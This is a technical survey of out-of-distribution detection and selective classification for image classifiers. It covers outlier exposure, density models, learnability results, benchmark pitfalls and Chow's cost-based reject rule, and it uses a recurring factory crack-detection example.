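Outlier exposure adds a second collection of pictures to the training, none of which belongs to any of the classes. The loss becomes

average of −log p_y(x) over familiar inputs + α × average of −(1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ(x′) over outliers

Here y is the correct class, K is the number of classes, and α sets how much the outliers count. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With three classes, an outlier assigned probabilities of one third each adds 1.10, while one assigned 98%, 1% and 1% adds 3.08. Training therefore lowers the classifier's confidence on the outliers and may also lower it on similar inputs. A variant based on the energy score penalises any outlier whose energy falls below a chosen margin.

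The method requires retraining but adds no computation when the classifier is in use. Suitable outliers are hard to find. Hofmann and colleagues mention detecting faulty machines from their sound, where recordings of normal machines are plentiful but faults are too rare to supply a varied collection. The factory could easily photograph bolts and gloves, or download a million pictures of other things, but cracked parts would be scarce for the same reason that the original collection lacked them.

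### Networks built to respect distance

Some designers build the network so that different inputs cannot end up with the same features. They constrain the layers to satisfy

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where a and b are positive constants and ‖·‖ is a distance. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit prevents small changes from having huge effects. The last layer is then often a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Confidence therefore falls far from the training data, unlike the softmax confidence of the networks that Hein and colleagues analysed. Capelli and colleagues point out that methods built into a network's design cannot be applied to an existing model without retraining it.

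A harder problem is that the distance between two photographs is a poor measure of how much the parts differ. Suppose a photograph has a million pixels, each with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the lamp dims by 10%, every pixel drops by 0.05, and the distance from the original is √(1,000,000 × 0.05²) = 50. If a crack darkens 200 pixels by 0.4, the distance is only √(200 × 0.4²) = 5.7. A network that preserved these distances would rate the dimmer lighting as far more unusual than the crack.

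### Models of how likely a photograph is

A density model estimates p(x), the probability density of an input under the training distribution, without using the labels. Photographs with a low p(x) can then be flagged as unfamiliar. This seems like the most direct way to find them, but it requires training a second model, which may be larger than the classifier. Density models also sometimes assign a higher p(x) to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, and Li and colleagues give several reasons for this.

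In many dimensions, the point with the highest probability density can lie far from almost every sample. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all the numbers are zero, at about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the density of an ordinary sample, but almost every sample lies at a distance of about √10,000 = 100 from that point. For the same reason, a blank grey picture can have a higher density than any real photograph. Checking whether an input's distance from the centre is typical would flag the all-zero point, but checking the average of its numbers would miss it, because an average of zero is typical. The training data do not determine which check to use.

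The density also depends on the units. Suppose a brightness is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so that 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If the camera stores the square of the brightness, these values become 0.01 and 0.81, and the first now has nine times the density of the second, even though the parts are the same.

A perfect model of the familiar data can still be a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x|unfamiliar)/p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar numbers separates the groups with an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also rates very low numbers as unlikely. A model centred far below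 zero fits the familiar numbers badly, but it rates lower numbers as more likely than higher ones and reaches 0.92.

Their experiments with images show the same conflict. They trained density models of various sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect pictures of animals and vehicles. Beyond a certain point, the better a model described the faces, the worse it detected the other pictures. An image generator trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting close-up pictures of textures. It could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy copies without having trained on them, presumably because it had learned local patterns that also occur outside its training images.

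### Adding distance to confidence

The distance score flagged the crack that softmax missed, so combining the two scores might help. Gogulapati tested this on the mistakes a classifier makes on familiar photographs. He trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. It classified 92.92% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly and got 708 wrong. His distance score was the average difference between a picture's features and the centre of its predicted class, after putting all the features on the same scale. He combined the scores with a logistic regression, which turns their weighted sum into a probability of error, and fitted it on 1,000 other pictures.

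| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted | Errors in the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| Top probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

Adding distance made the combined score worse, especially among the predictions ranked most reliable. The score took little time to compute (0.008 milliseconds per picture, compared with 0.268 for the classifier), so the objection is to its accuracy. Gogulapati suggests that distance added mostly noise, which reordered the many predictions whose top probabilities were close to 1. The logistic regression was also fitted to predict errors, which is not quite the same as ranking them, and it had only 76 errors to learn from. He did not test either explanation.

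Gogulapati also cautions that the finding comes from one network, trained once, on one collection of pictures. The distance ignores how features vary together, so a full Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance might do better. Despite the name ShiftGuard, the test contained no shifted or unfamiliar pictures, and he says it provides no evidence about detecting them. The result therefore doesn't contradict the crack example, in which distance flagged a new kind of part.

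### Whether the scores answer the right question

Li and colleagues object that a classifier's uncertainty concerns only which known label fits best, and this objection applies to every score based on logits. They similarly object that distance scores measure how unusual an input's features are. Neither kind of score directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, which is what an operator wants to know. Both often indicate this correctly, but when they don't, a better formula for the same quantity cannot help.

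Uncertainty between labels can be high for a familiar input. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label would be correct. Although these pictures come from the training distribution, the logit scores separated them from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Uncertainty can also be low for an unfamiliar input. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks confidently labelled many dogs as trucks. ImageNet networks were about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar pictures, and the scores did little better than guessing at telling the two apart. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar pictures, a threshold on the top probability that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. The average for the energy score was also above 60%.

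One example, from language, is less persuasive. A model was trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and it treated sentence pairs from image captions as familiar. Those pairs have the same possible labels as the training data, so the model may well label them correctly. In that case, accepting them is a failure only if the goal is to flag every unfamiliar input.

To test distance scores, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so training did little to make the network learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The same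 problem could occur in the factory with a fainter crack. If the crack's features were ℓ = 2 and s = 0.2, they would be identical to those of the scratch, and every score computed from them would be the same for both parts.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from such overlap. Using features from four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on pictures labelled familiar or unfamiliar. No real detector has this advantage. The oracle still could not fully separate new pictures into the two groups when the unfamiliar ones were difficult. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find a separation that a linear one misses, but a detector that has never seen unfamiliar pictures is unlikely to find it.

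The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse than the oracle, so the features contained some useful information that the distance didn't use well. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated a particular unfamiliar collection raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one collection made detection worse on others, so the factory's engineers would have to know what cracks look like to choose the right features for finding them. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in 19 tests on seven datasets. A classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs identified them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples did as well.

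### Replies to the critique

A confidence score can still be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. In Gogulapati's test, rejecting the 10% of pictures with the lowest top probabilities removed 60% of the classifier's errors. MathWorks' threshold on the top probability caught all 1,500 runs with unseen faults in its simulated chemical plant. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well and note that the plain softmax probability remains competitive with newer scores, but they argue that the failures are built in and will not disappear with a better score. A factory benefits from a score that catches most unfamiliar parts, but a good record with bolts and gloves doesn't show whether the score will catch cracks.

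Another reply is that sample outliers supply the missing information. When Li and colleagues compared outlier exposure with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, it improved detection for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits, probably because the digits looked so different from the training outliers. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on shifted pictures of the known classes, because the classifier had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. For the factory, this could mean catching more stray bolts but making more mistakes under the ageing lamp.

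An explicit "other" class had similar limits. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Wider pretraining is the most promising of these remedies. A network that has seen thousands of kinds of objects is more likely to have features that separate cats from dogs, or cracks from scratches. Li and colleagues agree that it generally improves detection, and found in a comparison of 54 networks that more accurate ones usually detected new classes better. But they caution that some of the best results came from networks whose pretraining had included the collection from which the "unfamiliar" pictures were taken, and that progress on difficult cases is slow. Even with the features of a very large network trained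 on internet images, the oracle's AUROC was below 95%, and the practical scores were well below the oracle.

They also added the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. This helped some networks recognise textures but did not clearly help on the other collections, and both scores fail when familiar and unfamiliar features overlap. They recommend that developers first decide whether they want a classifier to handle shifted inputs or flag them. They also recommend that researchers develop methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, such an estimate needs some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

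### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that without limits on what the unfamiliar inputs may be, no method can succeed in general. In their setting, a method receives n familiar examples and returns a rule that labels each input or flags it as unfamiliar. In use, a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the rule's expected loss is

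R = (1 − α) × (loss on familiar inputs) + α × (loss on unfamiliar inputs)

A method succeeds if, as n grows, its expected loss approaches the lowest that any of its available rules could achieve. It must do this for every permitted combination of familiar data, unfamiliar data and α, because it is trained without the unfamiliar data.

The first obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that 10% of familiar parts and 50% of cracked parts produce photographs in the same doubtful range, and that all other photographs are easy to classify. If a fraction α of parts is cracked, accepting the doubtful photographs gives an error rate of 0.5α, and flagging them gives 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better if fewer than one part in six is cracked, and flagging is better otherwise. The training photographs contain no cracked parts, so they can't be used to estimate α. Whichever rule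 the method returns will therefore be wrong for some values of α, and more training photographs won't help. If every combination of distributions is permitted, some will overlap like this, so the theorem applies to any method that can divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar in at least two ways.

Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap, detection is impossible in general if three conditions hold. First, the available rules have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), so they cannot divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way. Second, every input is flagged by at least one rule. Third, there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap can be learned only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that requirement, but this doesn't help in practice,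 because a million pixels with 256 brightness levels each allow 256 to the power of one million different photographs.

An extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for AUROC, so the problem isn't only due to choosing a threshold. Both papers also identify conditions under which detection is possible, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

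Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more optimistic result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by relaxing the definition of success so that the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown data. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not sufficient for detection, but detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A nearest-neighbour rule can then accept an input if a training example lies within τ of it and flag it otherwise. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

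The guarantee depends entirely on the gap. With photographs of good, scratched and dented parts, the factory's engineers can pick a τ and measure how often the rule flags each kind, but they cannot check whether cracked parts are far enough away in feature space. A faint crack with the same features as a scratch has a distance of zero.

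## How confidence scores are tested and what the results show

No score can detect every kind of unfamiliar input, so researchers compare scores by experiment, usually with the same test. They take a classifier trained on one dataset, such as ImageNet, and find other collections of pictures that show none of its classes. They compute the score for new ImageNet pictures and for each of the other collections, then measure how well it separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. They usually report AUROC, which here is the chance that a familiar picture scores higher than an unfamiliar one, and FPR95, the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

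The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar pictures researchers choose. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on EVA02-L, a large network that sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Even with the best score for each collection of unfamiliar pictures, FPR95 ranged from 1.2% for a collection of plants to 65.0% for one the researchers assembled themselves.

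### What AUROC and FPR95 leave out

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that AUROC covers every threshold, but a deployed detector uses only one. Suppose the factory is choosing between two scores. Score A ranks 80% of cracked parts below every familiar part and the other 20% above every familiar part. Score B gives all cracked parts the same value, which is higher than the scores of 20% of familiar parts and lower than the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar parts, A lets through 20% of cracked parts and B lets through all of them. But if inspectors could check a quarter of the familiar parts, B would catch every cracked part and A would still miss 20%.

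Similarly, with EVA02-L, the best AUROC was slightly higher on Rozumnyi and colleagues' own collection (0.842) than on the older IN1k-OOD (0.833), but the best FPR95 was much worse (65.0% against 48.2%).

FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, which *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, calls arbitrary. Papers also define FPR95 in opposite ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts, as described above. *What Information Matters?* (2026) instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and counts the familiar ones flagged by mistake. By that definition, score A gets 100% and score B gets 20%, which reverses their ranking. Neither definition accounts for how common unfamiliar inputs are. AUROC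 doesn't either, and *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

### Counting every wrong answer

Both measures also ignore familiar parts that the classifier missorts. Jaeger and colleagues, who want a score to flag wrong answers whatever their cause, recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To compute AURC, engineers sort the n inputs from most to least trusted, accept them one at a time, and average the risk over all the steps:

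AURC = (1/n) Σₖ (wrong answers among the k most trusted) / k

Suppose there are five parts, and the classifier is wrong about the third and fifth most trusted. The risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average to an AURC of 0.20. If the two mistakes had been the least trusted, the AURC would be 0.13, and if they had been the most trusted, 0.71. A lower AURC is better, and a developer can lower it by ranking the mistakes lower in confidence or by reducing their number.

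A test of confidence scores should also take the classifier's accuracy into account, because some methods for producing the scores change the classifier. A method could raise the AUROC for detecting mistakes by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes were easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which trains an extra part of the network to predict whether the answer is right. ConfidNet ranked its own classifier's mistakes better than a simpler method did, which averages the softmax probabilities from 50 runs with randomly chosen units switched off. But the simpler method's classifier made fewer mistakes, and on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the simpler method had the better AURC, 6.7% against 7.3%.

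Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare confidence scores that separate research communities had developed and seldom tested against each other. They tested the scores on familiar and distorted pictures, new hospitals and cameras, and new classes. No published method beat the highest softmax probability across all these conditions. On camera-trap pictures from familiar locations, a convolutional network's softmax probability had an AURC of 6.2%, compared with 9.6% to 14.3% for three methods that train a network to produce a confidence score. At new locations, the AURC was 7.0% for the softmax probability and 8.9% to 14.4% for the other three.

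New classes were the exception. Jaeger and colleagues tested these without counting the classifier's mistakes on familiar pictures, so that the result would reflect only how well the score handled new classes. Scores designed for OOD detection did best when the new pictures came from a very different source. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, using the highest logit instead of the highest probability lowered the AURC from 32.1% to 27.0% on pictures from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have the same style as the training data, using the highest logit raised the AURC slightly, from 31.2% to 31.8%.

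### One network trained in 56 ways

Most comparisons use one or two trained networks, so a score could rank first just because it suits those networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The unfamiliar images came from eight collections, ranging from animals and objects that resemble ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate a faulty sensor.

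Averaged over all the scores and collections, detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, which classifies 76.19% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Among more accurate versions, it declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the less accurate versions had trained on pictures altered to fool them, so the improvement may come more from that kind of training than from accuracy. The decline is too small to justify avoiding accurate networks, but it means a developer who raises accuracy with a better training method cannot count on better detection as well.

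Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods such as blending two pictures into one. These methods squeeze the features into a smaller range and make the top logits more alike, so familiar and unfamiliar pictures are harder to tell apart. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that the more accurate ones usually detected new classes better. The two findings need not conflict, because those networks also differed in their pretraining.

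No score was best in every test. The kind of unfamiliar picture accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and score accounted for another 21%, far more than either the network or the score alone. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, had the best average rank of the 21 scores, at 5.2. It did very well on the original ResNet-50 but only moderately well on some other versions. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers of the network with those of the training data, was more consistent. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than on the original network.

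Krumpl and colleagues also measured AUROC separately for pictures that the classifier got right and pictures that it got wrong:

| Score | Right answers against wrong ones, familiar pictures only | Familiar pictures classified correctly against unfamiliar ones | Familiar pictures classified wrongly against unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
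| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM distinguished unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones equally well whether or not the classifier had labelled the familiar ones correctly, but it was no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes. The top probability was good at finding mistakes but often failed to distinguish them from unfamiliar pictures. This largely explains why the softmax probability came first in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison but ranks low in many OOD detection tests. The factory could reasonably use the top probability to control the sorting arm and GRAM to select photographs for an engineer.

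### Whether the pattern holds for other networks

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) varied the network's design as well as its training. They tested 22 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and on a pretrained transformer that they fine-tuned. They sorted the unfamiliar image collections into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's features. For each case, they reported the group of scores that statistical tests could not distinguish from the best.

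They note that their results agree with Krumpl and colleagues' finding that the best scores depend on how the network was trained. Their results also agree with Jaeger and colleagues' finding that scores based on probabilities are best for finding ordinary mistakes, which held for both networks. On unfamiliar pictures, the best scores differed between the two networks. With the convolutional network, the energy and the top logit did best on near collections, and scores based on the geometry of the features did better on distant ones. With the transformer, the best scores for middle and far collections were mostly those that measure how much of a picture's features lies outside the main patterns in the training features.

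Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used AURC and a newer variant, AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted mistakes at every step by n, the total number of inputs, instead of by k, the number accepted so far. A classifier that makes one mistake on five parts and ranks it third by confidence has an AURC of 0.16. Another that makes two mistakes and ranks them last has a lower, and therefore better, AURC of 0.13 despite the extra mistake. Both classifiers have an AUGRC of 0.12.

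Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a network without using any unfamiliar pictures. Their method measures how tightly the features of each class cluster and how well they line up with the weights of the last layer, then recommends a shortlist, typically of about eight of the 22 scores. They fitted it on one convolutional design and applied it to another. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. But on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, so an operator still has to test the scores on the network that will run. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also caution that CLIP's features may represent industrial defects poorly, such as a scratch on a known part, so the factory could not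 rely on their CLIP-based method to classify cracks as near or far.

### Familiar classes among the unfamiliar pictures

Some test results are wrong because the "unfamiliar" pictures include familiar ones. *In or Out?* (2023) found pictures of ImageNet's own classes in widely used collections of unfamiliar pictures. In some collections they made up more than half, according to Balachandran. A detector that accepts such a picture is right, but the test counts it as a failure. If 30% of a collection is familiar and the detector accepts 95% of those pictures, its FPR95 is at least 28.5%, even if it rejects every unfamiliar picture. With the familiar pictures removed, many detectors proved better than researchers had thought.

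A cleaned collection can still be too easy, because its pictures come from a different source and may differ from ImageNet in ways unrelated to their class. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by searching ImageNet's own test pictures for objects that belong to none of its classes. Annotators checked 2,597 doubtful pictures and agreed that 655 showed such objects, including a fish called a Denison barb that had been labelled as an electric ray. The best FPR95 for EVA02-L was 65.0% on these pictures, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, the cleaned collection from *In or Out?*. Sampling error with 655 pictures is less than 3.9 points either way, too small to explain the difference. However, ImageNet's original labellers had mistaken all 655 for a listed class, so these pictures are harder than most of those a deployed classifier would receive.

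Balachandran found a data leak that made a detector look much worse than it was. A test on scanned office documents treated memos as the unfamiliar class, although both the classifier and the detector had been fitted on data that included memos. The detector's AUROC was 0.326. A value below 0.5 means that it tended to rate memos as more familiar than the documents it was supposed to accept, which was reasonable given that data. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data, retrained the classifier and refitted the detector, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance also rose, from 0.555 to 0.937.

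This leak seems uncommon in published image tests. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no case of it. Researchers usually take familiar and unfamiliar pictures from separate datasets, so a trained class rarely appears among the unfamiliar pictures. A team that builds a test from its own data can make this mistake more easily.

### Settings fitted to the test

Many scores have adjustable settings, such as how many neighbours to compare. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which describes a widely used set of tests, several earlier papers chose these settings using the same unfamiliar pictures they used for the final result. *OpenOOD v1.5* sets aside unfamiliar pictures for choosing settings, from different classes than those in the final test.

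Testing a confidence score on new pictures can overstate its performance if they come from the same collection as the pictures used to fit it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear rule that separates familiar from unfamiliar features, using half of an unfamiliar collection, and tested it on the other half. The average AUROC was 0.989 with networks trained on ImageNet and 0.945 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. When they fitted the rule on other collections and tested it on one not used for fitting, the averages fell to 0.917 for ImageNet and 0.747 for CIFAR-100. A score with no fitted settings did better on CIFAR-100, at 0.808. The rule had mostly learned to recognise a particular collection. Choosing a single constant on a separate collection did not inflate the results, so ordinary tuning of one setting appears to be safe.

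Knowing the unfamiliar classes in advance can make them much easier to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model that can compare a picture with the names of both familiar and unfamiliar classes. FPR95 was 6.0% when they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar classes, and 51.3% when they supplied names that a language model had guessed.

A team without unfamiliar examples might choose its settings using artificial ones, such as pictures of random noise. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that the results then vary considerably with the amount of noise, so the team has to choose that amount too.

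### Random seeds and other small choices

Even in a clean test, the ranking of confidence scores can depend on chance. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.27 percentage points. But the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score on pictures of house numbers varied by 50 points between the best and worst runs, and its rank among the seven scores tested ranged from first to last. The AUROC of the top probability varied by only 3.3 points.

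The top probability is not always so stable. When Szyc and colleagues trained a language model eight times to sort news articles, the AUROC of this score on a new topic varied by 36 points, although accuracy on the known topics stayed close to 97.5%. The training method also had a large effect. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.29 on house numbers after training on blended pictures, compared with 0.92 after training on pictures that had been shifted, rotated or stretched. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is far larger than the differences they saw between seeds for the energy score.

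By contrast, the choice of which 10,000 house-number pictures to use changed the AUROC by only about one point. More training runs would therefore help settle the ranking, but more test pictures would do little. In a large published comparison that Szyc and colleagues examined, the best and second-best scores differed by 0.1 to 2.5 points. Differences that small are not a good reason to prefer one score unless they persist over several runs.

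### What a published result is worth to another team

A published FPR95 applies to one network, one score and one collection of unfamiliar pictures, and changing any of these can move it by tens of points. A published figure of 17% therefore does not mean that a factory will miss 17% of its cracked parts. Published results are more useful for drawing up a shortlist of scores. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that a team using a network with standard training can start with the scores that lead the established tests. If the training was more elaborate, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, or else a test on the team's own network.

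Failures on very easy inputs predict how a confidence score will perform in other settings better than successes do, because a score that fails to flag random noise is unlikely to be safe anywhere. *In or Out?* found that many combinations of network and score failed on simple artificial images. The factory's engineers can repeat this check in an afternoon with black frames, noise and photographs of an empty belt.

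### Holding out a class, a site and a period

The engineers can run a more informative test by hiding part of their own data and treating it as unfamiliar input. To imitate a new class, they would remove every dented part, train the classifier on only good and scratched parts, and measure how many dented parts the score lets through. Jaeger and colleagues did this on a larger scale, withholding 40% of the classes in two of their datasets. The engineers must also leave dented parts out of the photographs used to fit the score, or they will repeat the mistake with the memos.

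Keeping the existing classifier and removing the dented parts only from the data used to fit a distance score would be quicker. Balachandran uses that shortcut to check for leaks. It would probably overestimate how well the score would detect cracks, because the network has already learned features that distinguish dents.

The engineers would imitate a new site by training on photographs from one camera or factory and testing on photographs from another. The labels still apply in this test, so AURC is the better measure, along with the share of correctly sorted parts that the score flags. They would imitate the passage of time by training on photographs up to a certain date and testing on those from the following month. A random split would not work, for the reason Beery gave.

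Testers should choose any settings on one held-out group and report results on others. They should also train each classifier with several seeds and compare the score with the top softmax probability. If 20% of 1,000 held-out dented parts pass a check based on the score, the margin of error from sampling is about 2.5 percentage points. The margin is wider if one fault in the press caused many of the dents.

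With only two kinds of damage on the classifier's list, inspectors can run only two tests of new classes. They could run ten by dividing the damage into finer kinds, such as pits, burrs and bent rims, and holding out each in turn. They should count only the parts the classifier accepts with a wrong label, since accepting a pit as "dented" does little harm. The worst of the ten results is more useful than the average. If cracks were an eleventh kind, drawn at random from the same range of damage, the score would have a 1 in 11 chance of doing worse on them than on any of the other ten. But cracks may be missing from the photographs because they have a different cause from the damage the press normally does, and then the chance could be much higher.

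## Turning a confidence score into a decision to accept, refuse or review

A confidence score affects what a system does only after someone decides which scores are too low to act on. The factory's sorting arm can put a part in the bin the classifier selected or in a tray for an inspector. Researchers call the second option abstention.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a review costs 2 euros and a wrongly sorted part costs 100. If the classifier is right about a part with probability p, acting on its answer costs (1 − p) × 100 euros on average. A review is cheaper when this exceeds 2 euros, so the arm should act only if

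p > 1 − (cost of a review)/(cost of an error) = 1 − 2/100 = 98%

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. It assumes that inspectors make no mistakes. If they missort 1% of the parts they review, the expected cost of each review rises to 3 euros, and the threshold drops to 97%.

When some errors cost more than others, the system calculates the expected cost of each possible answer and picks the cheapest, unless a review would cost less. Suppose shipping a dented part costs 100 euros, scrapping a good one costs 5, and a review costs 2. The arm can treat a part as good only if that is at least 98% likely, because a 2% chance of losing 100 euros has an expected cost of 2 euros. It can scrap a part if a dent is at least 60% likely, because a 40% chance of losing 5 euros also has an expected cost of 2 euros. Inspectors review the parts in between.

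Some operators cannot measure the harm of an error and the burden of a refusal in the same unit. A hospital, for example, may be unable to weigh a missed tumour against ten minutes of a specialist's time. It can instead set a maximum error rate among accepted answers and accept as many as possible, or fix the share of answers it accepts (the coverage) and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these two formulations and the one that weighs errors against refusals all lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts an answer if its expected loss is below a threshold, refuses it if the loss is above, and where necessary decides borderline cases at random.

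A change in the mix of inputs affects the formulations differently. Suppose 90% of parts each have a 0.2% chance of being missorted, and the other 10%, which are harder to classify, each have a 3% chance. The average is 0.48%, so a factory with a target of 0.5% can accept them all. If the harder parts become 20% of the total, the average rises to 0.76%, and the factory must start refusing some. Under Chow's rule, the factory refuses the harder parts in both cases, because a 3% chance of losing 100 euros is an expected loss of 3 euros per part, which is more than a review costs regardless of the mix.

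### When the score is too high

Chow's rule requires the true probability, but the system has only a score. The score does not have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If the classifier reports 99.9% when the true probability is 98.5%, the arm still makes the right decision.

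Suppose that under the ageing lamp, 10,000 parts a day score 99%, but the classifier sorts only 93% of them correctly. The arm accepts them all at an expected cost of 7 euros each, when a review would have cost 2, so the factory loses an extra 50,000 euros a day. Scores that are too low cost less here. If 10,000 parts score 97% and the classifier is right about 99.5% of them, the factory pays 2 euros per review to avoid an expected loss of 0.50, and wastes 15,000 euros.

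Inputs from a class missing from the training data can pass even a strict confidence threshold. *VX-One* (2026) reports tests in which a network-traffic classifier was trained without one family of attacks and then given attacks from that family. In five of seven tests on one dataset, the median top probability for these attacks was at least 0.999, so a 98% threshold would have accepted at least half of them. The classifier mostly labelled them harmless. Using the gap between the two highest probabilities instead of the top probability did not help.

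Recalibration can move scores to the correct side of a threshold, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling greatly improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but did not bring the order in which the system accepted answers any closer to the ideal. Ensembles did improve the order. The distance from the ideal grew as shifts became more severe.

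### When refusing more answers makes the rest worse

Refusing the least confident answers should make the remaining answers more accurate, and Doku (2026) sets out exactly when it does in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*. Suppose the threshold for accepting an answer rises from a to b. The answers accepted at a are those scoring at least b and those scoring between a and b, so their accuracy is a weighted average of the two groups' accuracies. Raising the threshold drops the second group, which raises accuracy if that group was less accurate than the first and lowers it if it was more accurate. Raising the threshold is therefore guaranteed not to lower accuracy if and only if the answers in every band of scores are no more accurate than all the answers above that band taken together.

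Doku concedes that this amounts to requiring that confidence mean what it should. The experiments are more informative, because they show when the condition fails. They concern systems that rank options, such as films to recommend, and fall back on a default when unsure. One model predicted film ratings, and its confidence in a prediction was a count of earlier ratings for the film, the user or both. The table gives the root-mean-square error in rating points, so lower is better:

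| Share of predictions refused | New users, confidence from counts | Later ratings, confidence from counts | Later ratings, confidence from an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
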